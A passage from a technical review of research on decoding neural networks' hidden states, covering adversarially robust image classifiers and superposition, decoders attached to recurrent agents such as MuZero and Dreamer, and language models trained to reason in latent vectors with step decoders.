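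The robust network had the advantage in every comparison except LPIPS with all three losses. Adding the discriminator loss improved the standard network's LPIPS by 0.166 and the robust network's by only 0.034. The hidden layers were frozen, so the discriminator loss cannot have added information to them. It may have made the standard network's decoder add plausible but invented texture, as discriminator losses can, and such texture may improve LPIPS even when individual pixels are wrong.

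The robust versions of two other classifiers were also easier to decode, with decoders trained on the pixel and feature losses:

| Classifier | Images | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, robust | PSNR, standard | PSNR, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | ImageNet, 143 categories | 65.0% | 48.7% | 18.35 | 21.06 |
| WideResNet | CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 89.4% | 17.38 | 22.14 |

Both also improved on SSIM and LPIPS. The decoded layer has 40,960 numbers and a CIFAR-10 image only 3,072, so a lack of room can't explain the standard WideResNet's poor reconstructions. The standard network either discarded detail or stored it in a form that the decoder couldn't decode. In the earlier example, a decoder that receives *h* = *a* + 100*b* can't separate the outline from noise in the texture, so it produces a blurred outline.

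The robust network's advantage also held for images much larger than those the decoders had trained on. On a set of high-resolution photographs, the robust AlexNet's decoder reached 18.36 dB, compared with 14.27 dB for the standard AlexNet's.

Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also applied the search to the robust AlexNet. The decoder scored higher than the search, with a PSNR of 17.23 dB against 16.72 dB and about twice the structural similarity. But the decoder has learned what photographs look like, so its higher scores don't mean that its images better reflect what the hidden layer contains.

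### Robustness, accuracy and easier reconstruction

The drop in accuracy is large. VGG-16 lost 16 percentage points on ordinary images, while its accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 0% to 23%. The accuracy of Engstrom and colleagues' ResNet-50 fell from 76.1% to 57.9% on ImageNet, and from 98.0% to 92.4% on the nine broad categories.

The drop in accuracy may itself make the layers easier to decode. Schneider and Vlachos found that a classifier with random weights was easier to decode than a trained one, so a less accurate network might have discarded less of the image. The right control would be a standard network with the same low accuracy, but Rojas-Gomez and colleagues compared each robust network with a more accurate standard one.

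Another of their experiments offers some evidence. They trained five AlexNets against changes of different maximum size, then trained a decoder for each on part of ImageNet, using all three losses:

| Maximum change in training | Accuracy | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 53.7% | 13.12 | 0.20 | 0.657 |
| 0.5 | 49.9% | 14.41 | 0.26 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 43.8% | 15.50 | 0.30 | 0.614 |
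| 3 | 39.8% | 15.53 | 0.26 | 0.629 |
| 4 | 36.3% | 15.61 | 0.25 | 0.644 |

Training against the smallest change lowered accuracy by less than 4 points and produced half of the total gain in PSNR. Going from 2 to 4 lowered accuracy by another 7.5 points, barely raised PSNR and made the other two measures worse. If low accuracy alone made a layer easy to decode, the reconstructions should have kept improving. The table also suggests that fairly small changes are the better choice for training a readable network.

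### Superposition

Most recent explanations start from how a hidden layer stores its features. Researchers often describe a hidden state as a sum in which each feature *i* has a direction *fᵢ* and a strength *aᵢ*:

$$h=\sum_i a_i f_i$$

A layer with 20 units has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another. A network can store more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The features then interfere with one another, so anything that reads feature *j* from the layer also picks up *aᵢ*(*fᵢ* · *fⱼ*) from every other active feature *i*. This does little harm when few features are active at once, but an adversarial change can activate many. If 100 features each overlap with feature *j* by 0.1, raising all of them by 0.05 raises the reading for *j* by 0.5, even though *j* has not changed.

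*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) stud ​ies toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. In networks this simple, the weights show how many features each unit represents. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. When Gorton and Lewis trained the networks on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial inputs, superposition fell. In one pair they compared, the standard network had about twice as much interference between features as the robust one.

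The true features of a real classifier are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders. These have a hidden layer wider than the one they reconstruct, but only a few of its units can be active at once. With the same number of active units, the autoencoders reconstructed the layers of robust ResNet-18 classifiers more accurately than those of a standard one. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition in the robust classifiers, but acknowledge that the measure is indirect.

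Less superposition could explain why the layers are easier to decode, since a decoder would have less interference to deal with. This link is still a conjecture. Gorton and Lewis measured how well an autoencoder reconstructs a hidden layer, not how well a decoder reconstructs the image.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples, but that networks can be vulnerable for other reasons too. They built a synthetic task in which they could control superposition exactly. When the hidden layer had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps between features.

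In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) uses the same toy networks to study how the training has this effect. Elimadi proposes that the network drops its non-robust features and needs less overlap because it has fewer features to store. Non-robust features, like the faint texture in the example above, are useful on ordinary inputs but can be reversed by a small change.

In one test, Elimadi multiplied the strength of 30 out of 100 features by 6 and the strength of the other 70 by 0.2. The robust network dropped exactly the 70 weakened features at all four levels of sparsity tested. The standard network kept all 100 features at two of those levels.

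The experiment's design made this perfect match likely. The adversarial changes could be a tenth as large as the average input, and the strong features account for almost all of an input's size. By a rough calculation from the published settings, a single change could be at least five times as large as a faint feature. The network therefore gained little by storing the values of faint features, which the attack could easily swamp. Features in real images don't divide so clearly into strong and faint, and Elimadi describes the setup as an approximation.

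### When robust networks use more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial-example training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders, but counted features. If *pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total activity, the effective number of features is

$$F=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

*F* is 4 when four features are equally active, and close to 1 when one of them accounts for nearly all the activity. Dividing *F* by the number of units in the layer gives a measure of superposition.

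The effect of adversarial training on the number of features depended on how hard the task was relative to the size of the network. When small networks had to distinguish only two classes of image, they had up to twice as many features as standard networks. With ten classes, they had up to 60% fewer. Networks with 8 hidden units lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features and the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. Bereska and colleagues suggest that networks with spare capacity add features that defend against attack, while those without it have to drop features.

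These results don't necessarily contradict those of Gorton and Lewis, who trained their ResNet-18s on ImageNet, a much harder dataset. The two papers also measure superposition differently, and both measures depend on how well the sparse autoencoders work.

However, these findings make it hard to explain readable layers by a smaller number of features. The WideResNet that Rojas-Gomez and colleagues tested is a wide network trained on CIFAR-10, and Bereska and colleagues would expect the number of features to rise in such a case. It also showed the largest gain in PSNR, 4.8 dB. Nobody has counted its features, so this is only suggestive. Bereska and colleagues raise the possibility that robust networks replace uninterpretable features with a richer set of interpretable ones. If so, the kind of feature would matter more than the number.

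### Simpler layers and smaller circuits

Even if a hidden layer is easy to read, the computation that uses it could still be complicated. In September 2026, Elimadi tested this on GPT-2 Small, an older language model, in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*. One version of the model was trained on adversarial examples made by slightly altering the vectors that represent words, since words themselves can't change by tiny amounts. Another version received the same amount of further standard training on the same text.

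The main task was to complete sentences such as "After Anna and Tom met, Tom gave the book to" with the right name. Both versions did so more than 99% of the time. The robust version's layer was slightly easier for a sparse autoencoder to reconstruct, and 1,196 of its features were active on the task, compared with 1,612 in the standard version.

Elimadi then looked for the circuit behind the behavior, meaning the connections between the model's parts that produce it. The test keeps the highest-ranked connections and gives all others the values they would have if the names in the sentence were swapped. It then measures how much of the model's normal preference for the right name remains. These are the numbers of connections needed, out of 32,491:

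| Preference retained | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The circuit that roughly accounts for the behavior was no smaller in the robust version, but the one that accounts for nearly all of it was much smaller. The standard version apparently relies on thousands of connections that each contribute a little. The advantage at 90% and 95% also appeared in the other robust versions and in a pair trained on different text. But the result covers only one small language model and one task. On a second task, comparing years, the robust version performed clearly worse, so its circuit sizes there can't be compared fairly with the standard version's.

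### A readable network in place of a standard one

The readable features of a robust copy of a classifier can't be used to explain the original. On ImageNet, Engstrom and colleagues' standard network classified 76.1% of test images correctly and their robust one 57.9%, so on at least 18% of the test images the standard network was right and the robust one was wrong. Whatever the standard network used to classify those images is either missing from the robust network or too weak there to decide the answer, so inverting the robust network's hidden states can't reveal it. If Elimadi's account also holds for real classifiers, the missing part consists largely of the features that people find hardest to see, and those features most need explaining.

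The two networks may give the same right answer for different reasons. In the dog and cat example, both recognize an ordinary dog, but only one uses the texture.

The readable features can help explain the robust network, so the method is most useful where people can use that network in place of the standard one. In some tasks, the switch doesn't reduce accuracy. Croce and colleagues tested CLIP on judging which of two images is more similar to a third, with human judgments as the correct answers. One version of CLIP agreed with people 85.1% of the time, and its robust counterpart 91.1%. Under attack, the original's accuracy fell to zero, while the robust version's fell to 71.8%.

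The training method also kept the robust version close to the original. For an original encoder φ₀ and a robust encoder φ, it minimizes

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\lVert\varphi_0(x)-\varphi(x+\delta)\rVert_2^2$$

The robust encoder therefore has to map an altered image to nearly the same vector that the original encoder produces for the unaltered image. The two encoders should largely agree on ordinary images, which makes the robust one a better substitute for the original than a classifier trained from scratch. They still differ on unusual images. The search ended in noise with the original encoder and in a recognizable picture with the robust one, so even close agreement on photographs doesn't mean that the two networks respond to the same features.

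## Recurrent networks with a decoder attached to their state

A recurrent network carries its hidden state from one step to the next, so researchers can train a decoder to recover more from it than the current input. The decoder might predict observations that haven't arrived yet, or draw a game position that the network has only simulated. The Sokoban network developed a readable plan without being trained with a decoder. Most researchers who add a decoder to a recurrent network do so to improve performance, and only a few have examined what the decoder produces.

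### Predicting the observations to come

A single observation often leaves out important information. For example, a photograph of a moving robot shows the positions of its joints but not their speeds. A recurrent network can work out the speeds from earlier observations and keep them in its hidden state, but the task loss rewards this only indirectly.

Venkatraman, Rhinehart and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive-State Decoders*, added a loss that rewards it directly:

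$$R=\sum_t\big\lVert F(h_t)-\phi(x_{t+1},x_{t+2},\dots)\big\rVert^2$$

Here *hₜ* is the hidden state at time *t*, *F* is the decoder, and φ computes statistics of the next *k* observations. The network minimizes the task loss plus λ*R*. In the main experiments, φ returned the observations unchanged, and the decoder was a linear function plus a constant. The idea comes from older models that define a system's state as whatever is needed to predict its future observations.

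Suppose an object moves at a constant speed *v* and the network observes only its position *x*. The next two positions are *x* + *v* and *x* + 2*v*. If a linear decoder can recover both, it can also recover the speed, which is the difference between them. If the decoder had to recover only the next position, the network could store *x* + *v* without representing the speed separately.

The researchers first tried the loss on predicting the next observation of a simulated pendulum, helicopter or hopping robot. It often reduced the error and sped up learning, as expected when the auxiliary loss and the task loss have nearly the same target. In a harder test, networks imitated an expert that balanced a pole on a moving cart. The networks received only positions, while the expert also received speeds. The decoder raised the reward by 73% for networks with an LSTM and by 42% for those with a GRU,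 a simpler gated layer. Predicting further ahead gave better results.

The gains were smaller when networks learned from rewards alone. In five experiments with simulated swimming, running and hopping robots, *Predictive-State Decoders* reports average improvements of 6% to 15%. All were statistically significant, but each was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The researchers also tried eight values of λ, and for every *k* some values gave worse results than using no decoder. Choosing the best of several values favors the decoder, because the baseline has only one setting.

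Venkatraman and colleagues measured performance, not whether the hidden states came to contain quantities such as speed. *SkyNet* (2026) reports a test for such quantities in a game with hidden cards. In an agent trained with auxiliary prediction losses, linear probes explained 8% of the variance in the total of the agent's own hidden cards and 17% in the total of its opponent's. The paper concludes that the agent trained without these losses discarded this information. However, the probes had positive scores for both totals only after an additional step called ego conditioning, so the losses may not be the only cause.

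### Reconstructing the view in a maze

*Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) compared reconstruction with other auxiliary tasks. The agents explored three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view and earned points for collecting apples and reaching a goal. The baseline agent had convolutional layers followed by an LSTM and learned only from these points.

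One version of the agent also had to reconstruct the pixels of its current view. Another had to predict how much each part of the view would change. A third used "pixel control", in which the agent learned which actions would most change each small square of the view. Pixel control served only to train the layers it shared with the main task, and the agent never used it to choose actions.

The researchers compared the methods on three maze levels and retuned the settings, including λ, for each method on each level. Agents trained with reconstruction learned faster than the baseline at first but finished with lower scores. Predicting changes worked better than reconstruction, and pixel control worked best.

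Jaderberg and colleagues suspected that reconstruction put too much weight on irrelevant parts of the view, because objects that earn points are rarely visible. An apple six pixels wide would cover only about 0.5% of the agent's 84 by 84 view, while the textures of the much larger walls and floors often shimmer and pulse. Balestriero and LeCun later described the same problem for image classifiers.

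The researchers didn't test this explanation by checking whether the hidden states lacked information about the apples. It may also be incomplete, because pixel control also applies to the walls. Unlike reconstructing the current view, learning to control the view requires an agent to represent the effects of its actions, which it also needs to do to find its way through a maze.

### Decoding the positions that MuZero imagines

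MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, plans without being given the rules of the game. One network encodes the current observation as a hidden state. A second, the dynamics network, computes the next hidden state from the current one and an action, and MuZero applies it repeatedly to simulate a sequence of moves. A third network estimates the value of each simulated state and suggests moves. The hidden states only need to support these estimates and the prediction of rewards, so they don't have to represent anything a person would recognize as a board.

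Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, added a decoder *d* to see what MuZero imagines. They trained it with the rest of the system on

$$L_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda\sum_{k=0}^{5}\ell\big(o_{t+k},\,d(s_{t+k}^{(k)})\big)+\lambda_c L_c$$

where *o* is the true observation and the state inside the decoder is one that MuZero has imagined *k* steps ahead. *L_c* is a consistency loss that pulls imagined states toward the ones MuZero computes from the real observations. The researchers used it only for Atari video games.

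Unlike the decoder in the Game of Life experiment, this one was trained on the correct observation for each of the first five imagined steps. Because the decoder's loss also changed the hidden states, the decoded pictures are only weak evidence about the hidden states of a MuZero trained without a decoder. Guei and colleagues trained such a model as a baseline, but used it only to compare playing strength.

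In Go (on a 9 by 9 board) and Gomoku, a five-in-a-row game, the decoded boards were accurate for the first few simulated moves and blurry after 20. In the Atari games, errors appeared sooner, especially in small moving objects such as the ghosts in Ms. Pacman. The researchers also had MuZero simulate whole games from the first position. A coarse summary of the decoded output still followed the real game in Go and Gomoku, but in the Atari games it did so only when MuZero simulated five steps at a time.

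Training covered five imagined steps in both kinds of game, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. Guei and colleagues attribute it to the greater visual complexity of Atari games. Another likely reason is that a list of moves almost determines the board in Gomoku and Go, because each move places a stone at a chosen point and only captures in Go complicate this. In Ms. Pacman, the player's actions don't determine where the ghosts go.

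A decoded picture can also omit something the hidden state contains. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks, the decoder failed to draw the ball even when MuZero had just encoded the real screen. Yet the agent averaged 359 points, and it almost certainly had to track the ball to do so. The ball covers only a few of the screen's 9,216 pixels, so leaving it out adds little to the decoder's reconstruction loss. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, trained linear probes on two other networks that predict Breakout screens. These probes, trained to recover only the ball's horizontal position, explained 81% and 85% of its variance.

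The decoder had no consistent effect on playing strength:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The lead of 89 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 62% of games, could easily be due to variation between training runs. When Guei and colleagues trained Go networks with λ set to 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, the ratings were 1,131, 919, 1,089 and 947, with no trend as λ increased.

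In contrast, λ clearly affected the decoded pictures. Go boards contained misplaced stones when λ was below 1. In Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong at λ = 15 and much better at 25. Raising λ in these ranges made the hidden states more readable without clearly making play worse.

Hamrick and colleagues (2020) had earlier found similar results in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, when they added a reconstruction loss to MuZero in five environments, including Sokoban and a simulated humanoid. Final performance was about the same, but MuZero began improving sooner in every environment except the humanoid. In one swinging task, a version of MuZero that searched only during training earned almost no reward without the reconstruction loss and some with it. The researchers concluded that the loss made the imagined states more accurate.

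### Why blurry predictions need not ruin a plan

MuZero chooses moves with a tree search over many continuations of the game. The search has no access to the rules, so it also includes impossible continuations, such as placing a stone on an occupied point or playing on after someone has won. Guei and colleagues decoded the states in one Gomoku search tree and found clear boards for legal positions and blurry ones for impossible positions. If this holds more generally, an observer could use blur as a sign that MuZero has reached a state unlike those it was trained on.

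The value estimates remained accurate for about ten moves past the end of a game, although the decoded boards were already blurry. The network that estimates values takes the hidden state as input, not the decoded board, so its estimates can be accurate even when the decoding is poor.

The search also averages many estimates. If one is 0.3 too high and another is 0.2 too low, their average is off by only 0.05. In Go, averages over 15 or 30 successive imagined positions were much more accurate than single estimates. Averaging made little difference in Pong, where the errors tended to go in the same direction but stayed small.

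This compensation has limits. More search improved play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations. Guei and colleagues suggest that errors in the imagined states accumulated until they harmed the search.

### Networks that imitate textbook algorithms

*Richer Representations for Neural Algorithmic Reasoning via Auxiliary Reconstruction* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) used reconstruction to improve networks that carry out algorithms step by step. The method was tested on CLRS, a benchmark of 30 algorithms from a standard textbook. The networks train on problems that typically have about 10 items and are tested on problems with up to 64.

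One of the algorithms, depth-first search, explores linked nodes by following each path as far as possible before turning back. It marks unvisited nodes white, discovered ones gray and finished ones black, and records when it discovered and finished each node. CLRS calls these intermediate values "hints". At each step, the neural network receives the current hints and must predict the next ones.

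An encoder turns the hints into a vector for each node. A processor, which is applied again at every step, updates these vectors by passing information between nodes, and a decoder turns the result into the next hints. Since training provides the correct hints at every step, the network already produces a readable record of its progress. Huang and colleagues added a second set of decoders for a different purpose, to make the encoder keep more information about the current hints:

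$$\sum_t\Big(L_{\text{pred}}^{(t)}+\lambda L_{\text{rec}}^{(t)}\Big)$$

The prediction loss compares the predicted next hints with the correct ones. The reconstruction loss compares the current hints with those recovered from the encoder's output, before the processor runs, so it does not directly train the processor to keep its hidden states readable.

The researchers also redesigned the encoder. The old one applied a separate linear layer to each kind of hint. The new one adds a graph layer, which combines information from neighboring nodes, and a gate:

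$$z(v)=g_v\,\bar z(v)+(1-g_v)\,z_0(v)$$

For node *v*, the linear layers output *z*₀ and the graph layer outputs *z̄*. The reconstruction decoders receive *z̄*, while the processor receives *z*, a mixture of *z*₀ and *z̄* controlled by the gate *g*. If *g* were 0, the processor would receive nothing from *z̄*, although the reconstruction loss would still train the linear layers beneath the graph layer.

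In another version, the researchers hid some of the hints and trained the network to fill them in. For example, a node with a discovery time but no finishing time must be gray. The encoder can't solve this task by copying its input, so it has to learn how the hints relate to one another.

These are the average scores in percent, with the overall figures in the last row:

| Type of algorithm | Number | Original network | New encoder and reconstruction | With masking |
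|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs | 12 | 86.7 | 93.8 | 94.7 |
| Sorting | 4 | 86.5 | 92.1 | 90.5 |
| Dynamic programming | 3 | 86.6 | 88.2 | 87.6 |
| Geometry | 3 | 96.2 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
| Search | 3 | 61.1 | 58.9 | 61.2 |
| Strings | 2 | 63.4 | 62.7 | 74.7 |
| Greedy algorithms | 2 | 92.7 | 93.1 | 94.4 |
| Divide and conquer | 1 | 78.8 | 79.2 | 81.5 |
| All | 30 | 83.63 | 87.11 | 88.41 |

Graph and sorting algorithms account for the whole increase from 83.63% to 87.11%, because the changes in the other groups add up to a slight loss. Depth-first search rose from about 60% to nearly 100%, which alone accounts for more than a third of the increase.

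The further increase to 88.41% is less certain. About 60% of it comes from the two string algorithms, whose score had a standard deviation of almost 19 points over four runs. The researchers also tried five masking ratios and reported the best results, which favors the masked version.

Two further experiments help separate the effect of the reconstruction loss from that of the new encoder. With the loss but the old linear encoder, the network improved only marginally, and only on some tasks. Huang and colleagues conclude that reconstruction needs a more capable encoder. But they also trained the new encoder with several values of λ, including 0, which removes the loss, and scores on graph algorithms were stable across all of them. Since those algorithms account for about 80% of the average gain, most of that gain probably came from the new encoder. The paper shows these results only as plots,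 so the exact split is unclear.

Plain reconstruction might add little here because a linear layer can copy a few hints into a longer vector, so the old encoder may already have kept them all. Masking gives the encoder more to learn, but Huang and colleagues did not report a version with masked inputs and no reconstruction loss.

### When reconstruction helps and when it wastes capacity

Whether reconstruction helps depends partly on how much of the observation matters. Every stone on a Go board can affect the game, and the hints in CLRS are the values the algorithm works with, whereas a maze view consists mostly of walls. The benefit also depends on what else the network can learn from, as experiments with Dreamer show. Dreamer is an agent that learns a recurrent model of its environment and trains on sequences that the model generates. Its standard version learns partly by reconstructing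 images from its hidden state.

In *Dreamer-CDP*, Hauri and Zenke (2026) tested variants of Dreamer on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which rewards are rare. The standard version scores 14.5%, but only 3.2% without the reconstruction loss. Most of the remaining training signal came from rewards and from a loss that makes the hidden state predictable. A network can make its state predictable by leaving out most of what it observes, unless a reconstruction loss prevents this.

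Hauri and Zenke replaced reconstruction with a loss for predicting the encoder's compressed description of the next image, and the score rose to 16.2%, which is not significantly different from the standard version's. They then trained a separate decoder to produce pictures without letting it change the network. Researchers can therefore inspect an agent with a decoder even if they didn't train the agent with reconstruction.

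Morihira, Nahar and colleagues (2026), in *R2-Dreamer*, tested the effect of small objects more directly. They replaced Dreamer's reconstruction loss with one that matches the hidden state to a compressed description of the image and discourages redundancy. On 20 standard control tasks, the new agent performed about as well as Dreamer and trained 1.59 times as fast. They then shrank the important objects in five tasks, for example reducing a ball to a twelfth of its original size. On these tasks, the new agent did substantially better than Dreamer. This fits the explanation that Jaderberg and colleagues gave for their mazes, though the replacement loss may also have other advantages.

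### Whether the networks use the decoded content

None of the studies of predictive-state decoders, maze agents, MuZero or textbook algorithms edited a hidden state to test whether the network uses the information its decoder recovers. Better performance doesn't show that it does, because an auxiliary loss can improve the shared layers in other ways.

Zhang did intervene on one of the Breakout networks by shifting its hidden states in the directions the probes had found. Larger shifts changed the network's predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. But almost any sufficiently large change to a hidden state will affect the output, and Zhang reported no comparison with random directions. Zhang also measured only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved to the intended place.

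In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran a much stricter test on a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They changed its hidden state once, to represent a different velocity for one object, and let the network predict the next 12 steps without further input. The predictions had to match the path a simulator computed for the new velocity and differ from the results of random edits and of edits meant for other targets.

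The hidden state has 192 numbers, but edits within a four-dimensional space were enough. The method worked in at least two of three newly trained networks, which was the standard the researchers had preregistered. Edits to an object's position failed the controls, so success with one quantity doesn't guarantee success with another. Liu and Chen had trained the network on examples with altered velocities, which may have made the successful edits easier. They found the directions for the edits by comparing hidden states, not by using a decoder.

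Researchers could run a similar test in MuZero by making the smallest change to a hidden state that adds a black stone to the decoded Gomoku board, at a point where it would give Black four in a row with both ends open. If MuZero uses the board that the decoder shows, its estimate of Black's chances should rise sharply and its suggested moves should include the winning fifth stone. A stone added to an empty corner should have little effect on either.

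## Language models trained to put their hidden reasoning into words

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it computes a hidden state, converts that into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one and uses it as the next input. If the model solves a problem in writing, people can read its steps. Some researchers train models to skip the words and feed the hidden state back in directly, which is faster but makes the steps unreadable. This state works like the hidden state of a recurrent network, and researchers have again tried attaching a decoder to it.

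### Reasoning steps without words

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut. After the question *x*, the model produces a series of latent thoughts,

$$z_k=H(x,z_1,\dots,z_{k-1})$$

where *H* is the last layer's hidden state at the latest position. After a fixed number of thoughts, the model goes back to producing tokens and writes its answer.

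Coconut's training starts with written solutions. For example, if a problem asks how many days it takes to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, the solution is 3 × 400 = 1200, then 1200 / 20 = 60. The model first learns to write every step. Then two latent thoughts replace the first step, four replace the first two, and so on until no written steps are left. The training loss covers only the remaining text. A thought therefore has to help predict the later text, but as Hao and colleagues point out, nothing requires it to preserve the step it replaced.

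On GSM8k, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-2 solved 34.1% with Coconut's six latent thoughts, 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning. A control replaced every thought with the same "pause" token, which gave the model extra positions to compute in but fed no hidden states back. It scored 24.1%, so the content of the thoughts seems to matter. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, the control did almost as well as Coconut, with 96.6% against 97.0%.

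Hao and colleagues also applied the model's output layer to the first thought, as in the logit lens. In a math problem, the most likely tokens were often intermediate values from the calculation. This method gives a few candidate tokens per thought, but not a complete reasoning step.

### A decoder for every step

Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut's training can break down when thoughts replace too many reasoning steps. GPT-2's accuracy generally improved up to four replaced steps, but at five it could fall to 12.5%, lower than with no reasoning. In the failed run, the thoughts had become almost identical. The average distance between them was 4.21, compared with 28.34 in a successful run of the same length. The thoughts decoded through the output layer mostly to numbers, without the plus and minus signs needed for a calculation.

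SIM-CoT adds a second language model as a decoder. The decoder receives only the thought *zₖ* and has to write the *k*-th step of the reference solution, *sₖ*. Apart from an overall scale, the training loss is

$$-\log p(a\mid x,z_1,\dots,z_K)\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q(s_k\mid z_k)$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives the correct answer *a*, and *q* is the probability that the decoder gives the correct step. The first term is the task loss and the second is a reconstruction loss for text. The second term's gradients flow through the decoder into the thought, and from there into the model that produced it.

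This loss penalizes collapse. If two thoughts are identical, the decoder must assign the same probabilities to both of their steps, so it can't predict two different steps well. With the decoder, the average distance between thoughts rose to 32.81, and training remained stable with up to eight replaced steps.

In normal use, the researchers remove the decoder, so the model is as fast as Coconut. They can put it back to read the thoughts. For a problem about 120 watermelons, the decoder produced the steps 0.3 × 120 = 36, 120 − 36 = 84, ¾ × 84 = 63 and 84 − 63 = 21, which solve it correctly.

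The decoder may have done some of this arithmetic itself. If the first thought held only 0.3, 120 and the multiplication, a language model could fill in the 36. But the second step begins with 120 − 36, which makes it more likely that the model had already computed 36.

Examples like this one from Wei and colleagues show that decoding can work, but not how often it fails. *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (2026) tested a different method that also has a dedicated decoder, and found that on about half of the questions the decoded text contained every intermediate result of the reference solution in the right order. Methods without a dedicated decoder, which were read through the output layer, did worse.

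### Accuracy with a step decoder

Wei and colleagues added their decoder both to Coconut and to CODI, a method that trains one model as teacher and student. The teacher writes out its reasoning, the student uses latent thoughts, and a loss pulls the student's hidden state just before the answer toward the teacher's. These are the scores on GSM8k, in percent:

| Model | Method | Without decoder | With decoder | Written reasoning |
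|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Coconut | 36.6 | 44.8 | 42.7 |
| GPT-2 | CODI | 42.0 | 42.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | Coconut | 33.2 | 42.2 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 1 billion weights | CODI | 52.7 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Llama, 3 billion weights | CODI | 60.8 | 62.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | CODI | 61.1 | 64.1 | 71.7 |

The decoder helped Coconut much more than CODI, perhaps because CODI's student already learns from the written steps through the teacher. On GPT-2, Coconut with the decoder did better than written reasoning. On the two largest models, written reasoning was still ahead by 7.6 and 9.2 points.

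SIM-CoT's gain over CODI on the smallest Llama model may be overstated. Wei and colleagues compared SIM-CoT with a CODI model they had trained themselves. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested the model that CODI's developers had released, which scored 55.5%, only 0.6 points below SIM-CoT. They also trained both methods on commonsense questions, where SIM-CoT scored slightly lower than CODI, at 64.4% against 66.4%.

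With the smallest Llama model, a decoder of the same size raised CODI's accuracy from 52.7% to 56.1%, but larger decoders, with 3 and 8 billion weights, lowered it to 50.4% and 50.0%. Training with a stronger decoder does less to simplify the model's hidden reasoning, which could explain a smaller gain but not a loss. Wei and colleagues suggest that the larger decoders represent information differently from the model, which makes joint training harder.

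Later methods vary what the decoder has to produce. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) distinguishes losses that recover the current step, as in SIM-CoT, from losses that predict later steps. In *CoLT*, a method for models that take both images and text, Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026) train a small decoder to write the next step from the current thought, much as predictive-state decoders predict the next observations. They also train the decoder so that, when it receives the previous written step, its hidden state matches the model's thought. In the published formula, this loss updates only the decoder, so it can affect the model's thoughts only indirectly.

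A separate decoder isn't always necessary. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (2026) describes one version with a decoder like SIM-CoT's and another that trains the model's own output layer to produce the written steps from the thoughts.

### A model that decodes its own thoughts

In *Think in Latent, Explain in Language*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues (2026) use the whole model as its own decoder. Their method, SELR, first has the model produce latent thoughts *z* and answer the question. The same model then receives the thoughts again, with an instruction *d* to write out the reasoning they contain, but without the question. The loss is

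$$-\frac{1}{|a|}\log p(a\mid x,z)\;-\;\frac{1}{|s|}\log p(s\mid d,z)$$

where *s* is the whole written solution and |*a*| and |*s*| are lengths in tokens. Both terms use the same model *p*, and they have equal weight, so λ = 1.

Withholding the question prevents the model from solving the problem again from its text, so the numbers in the decoded solution must come from the thoughts or be guesses. But when the model produces its answer, it can see both the question and the thoughts, and the loss doesn't stop it from ignoring the thoughts. Cui, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?*, found such shortcuts in several related methods by corrupting the thoughts.

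For math problems, Zhao and colleagues also tried training in two stages. In the first, the model produces one thought per written step and learns to decode single thoughts. In the second, it always produces six thoughts and learns to decode them all together. The table gives scores in percent for a Llama model with 1 billion weights, on GSM8k and three other sets of arithmetic problems:

| Training | GSM8k | SVAMP | GSM-Hard | MultiArith |
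|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stage, without decoding loss | 33.97 | 40.33 | 7.73 | 64.44 |
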